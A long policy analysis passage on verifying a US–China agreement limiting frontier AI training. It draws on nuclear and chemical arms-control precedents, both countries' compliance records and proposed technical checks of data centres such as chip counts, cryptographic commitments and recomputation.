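Most problems under the Chemical Weapons Convention have not been grave. UNIDIR (2023) finds that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of shortfalls, through measures from informal clarification to technical help. Members can take grave cases to the UN Security Council, but that would be of little use against the United States or China, since each has a veto there.

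### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to make any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this by tracking uranium and plutonium, which are rare, radioactive and the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Each state declares how much it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the results with the state's accounts and keep the material under surveillance between visits.

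The accounting itself is simple:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 4,000, ships 3,900 and ends with 590. Ten kilograms are unaccounted for, and the IAEA considers eight kilograms enough that it cannot rule out a bomb. But if the measurements have an error of 1 per cent, the figure for arrivals alone could be off by about 40 kilograms, so the ten-kilogram gap might only be measurement error. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well as checking the plant's accounts.

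Inspectors could keep similar accounts for compute, but a percentage error that looks trivial in one building could hide a frontier training run across a whole country. Suppose a country had five million AI chips and its records left 1 per cent of their work unexplained, equal to the full-time use of 50,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for the data centre with a night shift, those chips could do 10²⁶ operations in 58 days.

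The larger problem has been material that states never declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the original verification system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and its programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. In every such case, other countries discovered the programme or the state abandoned it before it had produced a weapon.

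In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. It requires them to declare more, including some facilities without nuclear material, and makes it much easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites, which intelligence agencies often tip them off about. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system. That is encouraging, but he found only a few known attempts at serious violations across all the kinds of nuclear treaty he studied, and a successful violation might still be unknown.

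Iran's case shows that inspectors' findings do not determine what governments do next. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States left that agreement in 2018 even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what would stop the United States from abandoning an AI agreement that China was keeping.

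Full safeguards apply only to countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the three other nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises can keep their weapons programmes closed to inspectors. They voluntarily offer some civilian facilities for inspection and can withhold others on grounds of national security. An AI agreement would probably resemble this arrangement more than full safeguards, because neither the United States nor China will give up military AI. Inspectors would then be working in two countries that each had a large, lawful and secret military sector.

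### India's two lists

India has gone furthest in formally dividing a mixed nuclear industry. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it exploded nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. Most suppliers refused to sell it reactors or uranium. In July 2005 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh and President George W. Bush agreed that India would separate its civilian and military facilities and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. In return, the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India.

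India drew up the lists in negotiation with the United States and published them in March 2006. The government kept a facility off the civilian list if it thought inspections there would harm national security. It also kept off facilities inside a larger complex of strategic importance, even if they did no military work. A reactor could be left off even if it supplied electricity to the public.

The plan covered 22 power reactors that were running or under construction:

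| Status under the plan | Reactors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Already under safeguards, or due to be under an existing supply deal | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | 6 |
| Newly opened to inspectors by 2014 | Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8 |
| Closed to inspectors | Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2, Kaiga 1–4 | 8 |

The fourteen inspected reactors had about 65 per cent of the generating capacity. India kept inspectors out of its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and out of Dhruva, a research reactor that made plutonium for weapons. It agreed to shut down Cirus, an older research reactor. It also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civilian or military. The IAEA approved the safeguards agreement in August 2008, and the main supplier countries lifted their restrictions the following month.

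Critics said the plan did not limit India's arsenal. The eight power reactors closed to inspectors could make plutonium, and physicists estimated that the large breeder reactor then under construction could produce more than 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, several times what India's military reactors were making. India was also short of uranium, and importing fuel for the inspected reactors would let it save its own uranium for weapons. Critics also objected to a clause in the safeguards agreement that let India take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped.

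Supporters replied that India had never offered to stop making weapons, and that inspectors would see eight more reactors. The plan gave reasonable assurance that India would not use the listed reactors and imported fuel for bombs, but none about how many bombs it would make.

The United States and China could each divide their data centres in the same way. The problem with India's uranium would then recur with chips, because China could reserve more of its Chinese-made chips for the PLA if it could import American ones for inspected civilian data centres. Both governments would also be tempted to use the rule about larger complexes, since a commercial cluster could escape inspection by sharing a campus with a classified one. Fusion would give China more such campuses to exempt.

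### Nuclear tests and joint experiments

When the two sides negotiated over a nuclear test ban in 1963, neither had yet accepted routine inspections on its territory. They disagreed about whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and about how inspections would work. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which worried opponents of a ban. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that judging how practical this was required assumptions about geology and engineering. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed.

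The United States and the Soviet Union eventually settled for a partial ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, so it needed no inspections. Both countries kept testing underground. Negotiators on AI could also limit a treaty to what outsiders can detect, such as the largest training runs, but they should expect work to shift to whatever the treaty does not cover.

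From 1976, a Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva to design a worldwide network for detecting underground nuclear tests, and tried out parts of it in international exercises. Its two decades of work shaped the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which relies on about 300 sensor stations. The treaty has not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The technical preparation still succeeded, and the stations are collecting data.

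In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions. They had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that distant seismic stations could measure explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists brought instruments to a test in Nevada in August, and Americans took theirs to one in Kazakhstan in September. The American method measured how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened a cable in a hole near the bomb, which showed how powerful the explosion was.

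Each military had to let its main rival place equipment close to a live nuclear device. The instruments measured the size of the blast, and the hosts could negotiate safeguards to keep them from revealing more about the device's design. Two years later the countries agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The experiment and the rapid improvement in relations at the time both contributed to this outcome.

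*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as an example of Cold War rivals working together on verification, and finds that research on AI verification may be particularly suitable for such cooperation. Each country could, for instance, set aside a small cluster of chips with no secrets on it. Visitors would try to detect an undeclared training run, while the hosts measured how much else the monitoring revealed. Daley suggests short cycles of testing that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. A cluster without secrets would be a much easier test than a working military data centre, so a method that succeeded there would still need a harder trial before anyone relied on it.

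### Separate lists or access everywhere

Separate lists expose few military secrets, and governments have been willing to accept them. They suit a promise that covers only the civilian sector. For example, if Chinese and American companies promised to test their public models, inspectors would not need to enter a military site to check.

A list of sites open to inspection is not enough to verify a commitment that also covers the military. The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons without exception, but the inspection visits of the 1990s did not include the Russian army's laboratories. A FLOP threshold that exempted military data centres from inspection would have the same weakness, because either country could do its largest training run in one of them.

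It might be possible to keep the exemption small. Inspectors could count the chips in each military data centre without learning what the chips were doing, and the agreement could cap the total. An army with 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The cap would give the other side time to notice a breach elsewhere, but it would be useful only if inspectors could trust the count and the army could not secretly use civilian chips as well. Both militaries would also probably want more than 10,000 chips.

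In principle, managed access to every site closes the gap. It has worked in the chemical industry, where most companies have no weapons to hide and the government has no reason to help them obstruct inspectors. Kelly thinks managed access failed in Russia because it requires a high level of cooperation. When a host who has already lied covers up a machine, inspectors become more suspicious. China and the United States distrust each other so much that even restrictions made in good faith would increase suspicion.

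Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes how Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on a system that would let inspectors check plutonium from weapons while its form was still classified. Scientists designed an instrument that would measure the plutonium's radiation but keep the detailed readings behind an "information barrier", so that inspectors would learn only whether the material met agreed criteria. The governments dropped the project when their politics changed, but scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

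This is the closest nuclear precedent for the hardware attestation that AI researchers propose. It suggests that verification is possible despite military secrecy, although the two governments spent six years on this promising method and never used it.

The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on what the parties promise. Lists would be enough for many company commitments, and they should be easier to draw up in China if the PLA does keep most of its chips on its own premises. A limit on all training would need at least some access to military sites. Fusion makes this harder because a government can call more sites either civilian or military as it suits.

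### Copies and conversion

Nuclear safeguards depend on plutonium being in only one place at a time. If it is still in an inspected store, nobody has put it in a bomb. An AI model is a set of files, so a laboratory can give the army a copy and still show inspectors the original. Even if an inspected data centre trained a model entirely within the rules, the PLA or the Pentagon could be using it the next day.

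Computing time resembles plutonium in that an hour a chip spends on a declared training run is not available for a secret one. Inspectors can therefore adapt the accounting methods of nuclear safeguards to limits on training, but not to rules about who may use a finished model. Because those methods don't extend to finished models, timing matters more for AI than for nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors try to detect missing material before a state can turn it into a weapon, which usually takes weeks or months. Daley warns that an AI monitor who discovers a forbidden run only after the laboratory has copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

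A civilian factory also takes time to convert. Workers may have to change the equipment before it can make a weapon, and inspectors may notice. But an operator can switch a data centre from a commercial task to a military one just by loading different software. An inspection that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence of how the data centre will be used even later that day, unless a device continues monitoring it after the inspectors leave.

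Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, like those of the missile sensor under the 1987 treaty, that trained experts can check against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable instrument can show that a model is safe. Research on the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Counting chips avoids this problem only because it does not establish what a model can do.

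Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified. Private companies lead AI development, while governments led nuclear weapons development. AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. It also changes too quickly for slow negotiations. The first difference makes AI more like the chemical industry, where private ownership has not prevented inspection. The second applies less to frontier models, which depend on large data centres.

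Baker is fairly optimistic about chip-based verification. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that states overcame in nuclear arms control. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. His argument depends on secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without revealing secrets, which engineers still have to develop.

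Baker also notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones. Inspectors started with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand later. The nuclear systems had decades to grow, and in one case it took a near-disaster in Iraq to persuade governments to strengthen them.

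## How China and the United States have kept earlier promises

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI agreement, but the arms control cases in their article involve Germany and the Soviet Union. China has made promises about missiles, nuclear tests, chemical and biological weapons, hacking and the South China Sea. It has kept some better than others, and in several cases nobody outside China can be sure whether it has complied.

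Much of the evidence comes from the American government, which is not a neutral judge. In its annual survey, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. State Department reports a "violation" only when it has decided that a country broke a binding agreement, and a "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. The department also found that the United States had met all of its obligations in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence, though the department keeps some of its findings in secret annexes.

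### Missile exports

In 1987 seven industrial countries agreed to restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly what a simple nuclear weapon requires. China did not join them, but early in 1992 it promised Washington that it would follow their guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions it had imposed the year before. The guidelines are voluntary and have no verification system, so the United States relied on its own intelligence.

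American agencies soon reported that China was sending M-11 missiles or their parts to Pakistan, and Washington imposed new sanctions in August 1993. China denied breaking its promise and threatened to reconsider it. The M-11's advertised range was just under 300 kilometres, but with a lighter load it could fly further. Chinese officials were also aggrieved that the United States had agreed in September 1992 to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft, which Beijing considered a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales.

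China and the United States settled their dispute over missile range in October 1994, when China agreed not to export missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, regardless of their advertised range. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in August 2002 it published export rules and a list of items that needed a licence.

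Reports of China selling complete missiles became much rarer, but sales of parts and technology continued. The United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying missile programmes in Iran and Pakistan, and in 2014 it indicted Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader it accused of supplying Iran for years. American intelligence agencies reportedly concluded in 2021 that China was helping Saudi Arabia make ballistic missiles. China says it enforces its own export laws and that American sanctions on its companies are illegitimate.

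The 2002 rules made it harder for Beijing to say it had no power over its exporters. But foreign governments still could not tell from the rules whether officials had failed to catch a company like Li's or had chosen not to. They would face the same uncertainty if a Chinese AI company broke a limit Beijing had accepted.

### Nuclear tests

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, then announced a moratorium and signed the treaty banning all nuclear explosions. Nobody has detected a large Chinese test since. In April 2025 the U.S. State Department expressed concern about China's adherence to its moratorium. In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno went further, telling a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a secret test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of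 Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

DiNanno said that China had used decoupling, which means muffling a blast by setting it off in a cavity. Opponents of a test ban worried about this technique in 1963. According to figures Liang takes from a 2012 study by the American National Academies, a cavity in hard rock can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty's worldwide network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

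The network recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day, but both were far too weak for CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it, to establish their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region of the Lop Nur test site that could fit an explosion. But earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when the data come mainly from one good station, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

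In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song responded that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and that this proved the charge groundless. The lack of a detection does not prove that, because the network could easily have missed a test of the kind DiNanno described. Li also accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Beijing had long worried about renewed US testing. Xinhua's *China urges US to honor nuclear test ban treaty* (2020) reports that on 8 June 2020, two weeks before the alleged explosion, China's foreign ministry urged Washington to honour its own suspension of tests.

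Inspectors could settle such a dispute by visiting the site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The United States is now trying other approaches. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make muffled tests easier to detect. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Visits to Lop Nur and the American test site in Nevada would be more useful than another exchange of statements.

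### Chemical and biological weapons

China has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. It declared former chemical weapons plants, said it no longer had any of the weapons, and has since received several hundred international inspections, mostly of its chemical industry. No inspection has publicly established a violation. China also has a strong interest in the convention because it obliges Japan to clear up the chemical shells its army left in China after the Second World War.

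The United States has never been fully satisfied that China complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2005 the State Department judged that China could still mobilise its industry to make chemical weapons and might not have declared all its facilities. More recently, American officials have worried about Chinese interest in drugs that could incapacitate people, and raised this at the convention's annual conference in November 2024.

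American suspicions about Chinese chemicals have also been wrong. In the summer of 1993, before the convention was in force, Washington said that the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. A search in a Saudi port, with American experts present, found no such chemicals. Washington declined to apologise, and Chinese officials still bring up the case. The inspection vindicated China, which gives Beijing a reason to see some value in inspections.

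The record on biological weapons is much harder to interpret. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and has filed the voluntary annual declaration every year since 1989. The U.S. State Department believes China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it continued for several years after China joined. None of the declarations mentions such a programme or the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the department thinks China once produced the weapons. China says it has never had biological weapons.

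The US State Department currently reports only concerns about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Chinese military medical institutions study marine toxins and other subjects that could have uses in weapons, and the department says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its old programme. By contrast, it says Russia has an offensive programme now. The convention has no inspectors, so China cannot easily prove its compliance even if it is complying. Chinese diplomats have for years called for new talks on a verification system. The United States rejected the last draft in 2001 but has become less opposed. In December 2022 it joined the consensus that set up the present working group, and in September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI verification system for the convention at the UN General Assembly. China's response to a detailed American plan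 would show whether it would accept checks on its military laboratories.

### Two promises made on the same day

On 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping appeared with President Barack Obama at the White House and made two promises that the PLA would have to help keep.

In one agreement, China and the United States promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give their companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes. It had no inspectors, but private security companies investigate break-ins for their customers and can often tell who was responsible.

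*Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, one of those companies, examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Of the intrusions, 182 were in the United States. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent in two years and reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, American intelligence officials quietly agreed that the attacks had declined.

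But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States had indicted five PLA officers for commercial hacking that May, and shortly before Xi's visit it signalled that it was preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the PLA and cracking down on officers who used state resources for themselves. FireEye credits all of these pressures and treats the agreement as one event in a longer change. It could count only the hacking it detected on its customers' systems, so some of the fall may reflect hackers becoming harder to catch.

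Thirteen of the groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise. In one case, hackers stole files on navigation software from an American technology company. FireEye points out that such software could have military or commercial uses, and that an investigator cannot tell which applies without seeing how the thief uses it. Under military-civil fusion, the same stolen file can go to both an army laboratory and a company. This makes it very hard to check a promise that forbids theft for one purpose but allows it for the other.

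In the spring of 2018 the US Trade Representative's office concluded that China had violated the 2015 espionage agreement. The office had an interest in that finding, which helped to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. In July the State Department would say only that it was monitoring China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). That December, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency. Beijing denied the accusations, as it has always denied stealing trade secrets. Most likely, commercial theft fell for two or three years and then revived, with the PLA doing less of it.

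Xi's other promise concerned the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that China and several neighbours claim. China had been building artificial islands there, and in 2014 its foreign ministry said the work was "mainly for the purpose of improving the working and living conditions" of the people stationed on them. Xi told reporters that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the islands. He did not define "militarization", and the remark was not part of a written agreement.

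Anyone could check, because commercial satellites regularly photograph the reefs. By the end of 2016, the pictures showed hangars for fighter aircraft and what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns. In 2018, American officials said that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. The Chinese government says that a country may defend its own territory, that the equipment is defensive, and that American naval patrols militarise the area. By any ordinary meaning of the word, China militarised the reefs, which Xi had said it did not intend to do.

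### Why some promises held better

| China's promise | How exact it was | How outsiders could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports | Vague in 1992, more exact from 1994 | Foreign intelligence | Fewer complete missiles, but continued sales of parts |
| No nuclear tests | Exact | Seismic sensors, which are weak for small tests | No known large test; a dispute about small ones |
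| No chemical weapons | Fairly exact | International inspectors | No proven breach; some American concerns |
| No biological weapons | Depends on purpose | Foreign intelligence | Nobody outside can say |
| No commercial cyber theft | Depends on purpose | Security companies | A fall, then a revival according to Washington |
| No militarisation of the Spratlys | Vague | Satellites | Broken, though China disputes this |

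Exact wording made promises harder to evade. The 1994 text on missiles closed a loophole that China had used, whereas the vague term "militarization" left room for almost any excuse. But exact wording did not stop the trade in missile parts, and it has not resolved the dispute about nuclear tests.

Outside monitoring was not enough either. The Spratly promise was the easiest of the six to monitor, yet China armed the islands in full view because it lacked a reason to stop. The United States protested and sent ships through the area, whereas before the cyber agreement it had indicted officers and prepared sanctions. The same leader made both promises on the same day, so this comparison holds more constant than most. However, a base in disputed waters is worth more to China than most stolen trade secrets and is much harder to give up.

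The PLA's involvement does not necessarily make a promise worthless, since the ban on nuclear tests has not openly failed. The PLA accepted that ban when China had just finished a series of tests and another large one would have brought worldwide condemnation. In the Spratlys, breaking a promise gave the PLA airfields and missile sites hundreds of miles from the mainland. How much the PLA stood to gain from a breach seems to matter more than whether the promise applied to it, which fits Coe and Vaynman's model.

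China has kept easier promises. For example, it built a nuclear security centre outside Beijing with the United States, which opened ten years ago. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit, experts from both countries met there in July, although rivalry has derailed official cooperation.

### Washington's record

Chinese officials and scholars complain less about American cheating than about American departures. The United States has left four major arms control agreements this century:

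| Agreement | Left in | Main American reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | 2002 | It wanted defences against countries such as North Korea |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 2018 | It considered the terms too weak |
| 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 2019 | Russia had built a forbidden missile |
| 1992 Open Skies treaty on observation flights | 2020 | Russia had restricted flights over its territory |

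The three treaties allowed a member to leave after six months' notice, and the United States gave that notice, so its withdrawals were lawful. The Iran deal was a political commitment with no exit clause. The United States also left it openly, but restoring sanctions took away what Iran had received for keeping its side.

A secret breach does a different kind of harm from a withdrawal, because the victim keeps restraining itself in the belief that the other side is doing the same. The United States and Britain did this while the Soviet Union was building biological weapons. After a withdrawal, both sides know the commitment has ended and can respond. Monitoring is a defence against secret breaches, but it cannot prevent a government from withdrawing.

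The United States has also reinterpreted an agreement to suit itself. In 2020 it announced that it would treat many large drones as if they were exempt from the strictest limits in the missile export guidelines, to make them easier to sell. Both governments interpreted the same guidelines in favour of their exporters, though the United States did so publicly and China had kept its M-11 shipments secret.

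The United States kept its promise to destroy its chemical weapons, but eleven years late. It missed the final deadline in 2012 and finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, with international inspectors checking the work.

American AI policy has been less stable than the country's treaty commitments. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) notes that agencies had finished most of the tasks in Biden's order, but that Trump's replacement put all the resulting policies under review. It also became unclear whether the government would complete a strategy for promoting international rules on AI, which Biden had requested three months earlier. In May 2025, the Commerce Department cancelled Biden's rule on exports of advanced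 chips two days before it was due to take effect. Yet Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the same department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls.

These were domestic policies, so changing them broke no promise to China. But the changes give Beijing a reason to doubt that an American president's commitment on AI would survive the next election. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to undo than an executive order, but three of the four agreements in the table were treaties, and presidents still withdrew from them.

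### What the record predicts

Six cases are too few to estimate how often China keeps its promises. Even if they had been chosen at random and China had kept three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share it keeps would run from about 12 to 88 per cent. These six were not chosen at random. They are well known partly because the United States complained about them, and promises that cause no trouble attract little attention. Secret breaches that were never detected, by either country, would also be missing.

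China has sometimes kept its promises when doing so was inconvenient. It stopped large nuclear tests, admitted chemical inspectors and tightened its export rules. But these cases give a rival no reason to accept a Chinese promise on trust, particularly if the promise is vague and breaking it would greatly benefit the PLA.

A limit on frontier training could be worded exactly, but the gain from breaking it might exceed anything at stake in these cases, and past conduct is a poor guide to what either government would do in that case. American conduct suggests that the exit clause matters too. Six months' notice gave rivals time to respond because new missiles took years to build, but after an AI agreement lapsed, a large data centre could finish a previously forbidden training run in about two months.

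## Checking declared data centres that also do military work

Suppose a commercial data centre has 50,000 AI chips, and its owner has sealed off 10,000 of them for the army. The host state has accepted a FLOP threshold and declared the site, so foreign inspectors know where it is and may enter the commercial halls. The inspectors want to know whether anyone has done a forbidden training run there, and the owner wants them to learn nothing else.

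Harack and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, published the main design for such a check in July 2025. They meant it to work even for secret military computing. Their estimate that states could verify data-centre rules after about five years of serious effort is based on this design.

### From counting chips to a yes or no

Inspectors would start with the chip count and cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose, and compare the count with the number of chips the owner declared. They would also have to trace the cables, because a cable not shown on the plans could carry computing jobs in and results out.

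The owner then has to account for the chips' time by keeping a register of what each group of chips did. The 50,000 chips provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the earlier speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirmed 99 per cent of the register, 360,000 chip-hours a month would remain unexplained, and a cheater would need 16 years to complete the run in those hours. If inspectors cannot look into the army's hall at all, another 7.2 million chip-hours a month go unexplained.

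The register contains only what the owner declares, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Inspectors need a record that the owner cannot rewrite later. Harack and colleagues would create one with cryptographic commitments. A device on the network turns each block of data into a hash, a short string of characters that does not reveal the data but would be different if anyone altered them. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask what data crossed the network on a particular night, the owner has to produce the original data, because anything else would give a different hash.

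*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that would fingerprint all traffic where a data centre's network meets the outside world. An optical splitter lets the owner read everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it consists only of hashes. The gateway also rewrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

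The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out, though it would not directly prevent the computation. A model that nobody can remove or use is worth little. At a mixed site, the army's hall would have to count as outside, with a gateway on every cable that connects it to the commercial halls. Otherwise the owner could train a model in the commercial halls and send it to the army's hall.

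Once the owner has committed to the records, the inspectors choose some at random. The owner sends the data, model and code behind them to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there rerun the work and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

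Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who had falsified one record in a thousand. A forbidden training run should be much easier to find. The 40,000 commercial chips can perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about a fifth of their annual capacity. If every record covered the same amount of work, 20 random checks would have nearly a 99 per cent chance of including part of the run. The inspectors would still have to recognise it, which depends on how well recomputation works.

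The neutral data centre then reports to both governments only whether the sampled work matched the register and obeyed the rule. An article in Lawfare describes the underlying principle, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data.

A neutral data centre would hold secrets from both countries, making it an attractive target for spies. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* instead proposes rerunning the samples on isolated computers inside the monitored site, so that confidential data never leaves it, even in encrypted form. An army would probably find that easier to accept, but the inspectors would have to trust equipment on their rival's territory.

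### Which evidence to rely on

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that keeps data hidden during processing and can attest to which code the chip ran. It could spread quickly because it is already available. The second adds devices to the network and leaves the chips unchanged. These devices would use mature technology, but nobody knows how hard or costly they would be to install at scale.

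Adding monitoring features to chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design the features and data centres would have to replace their old chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install external devices after perhaps several months of focused work. They suggest that states could use confidential computing and network devices together, so that a cheater would have to defeat both.

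Baker and colleagues take this idea further with six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what the chips did | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
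| Physical sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with the register | Probably needs trusted computers to rerun work |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

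The layers are most useful if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had an even chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But whistleblowing, interviews and human sources all rely on someone being willing to talk. A secret army unit is small, its members have passed security checks, and they face severe punishment for disclosure, so all three could easily fail together. Verification at a mixed site would therefore depend mainly on the technical layers, which still need the most research.

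The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Judging by these names, interviews and audits would be oversight-based, recomputing samples would be proof-based, and chip counts and power meters would be infrastructure-based. The paper also considers how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. This matters because a method designed entirely in one country would look suspicious in the other.

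### What the prototypes have achieved

Recomputation is difficult because rounding errors change the results. In one experiment, researchers gave a language model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. An inspector has to distinguish this harmless variation from cheating.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) largely solved this problem for running a finished model. Models usually choose each token, or fragment of a word, partly at random. If the owner and the inspector run the same model with the same random numbers, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match. The method detected a secretly substituted, compressed version of the model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It was less sensitive to small changes when the two sides used different types of chip, as a Chinese owner and an American inspector probably would.

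Training runs are longer and harder to repeat. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a run into segments and has the trainer commit to the state of the model at the start and end of each. The checker then reruns segments drawn at random after the trainer has committed, so the trainer cannot prepare those and fake the rest. Liu (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a similar combination of fingerprints and occasional reruns on language models at scales from 100 million to 2 billion, which is small by frontier standards. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult in training systems tuned for speed, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and a cheater may be able to hide within them.

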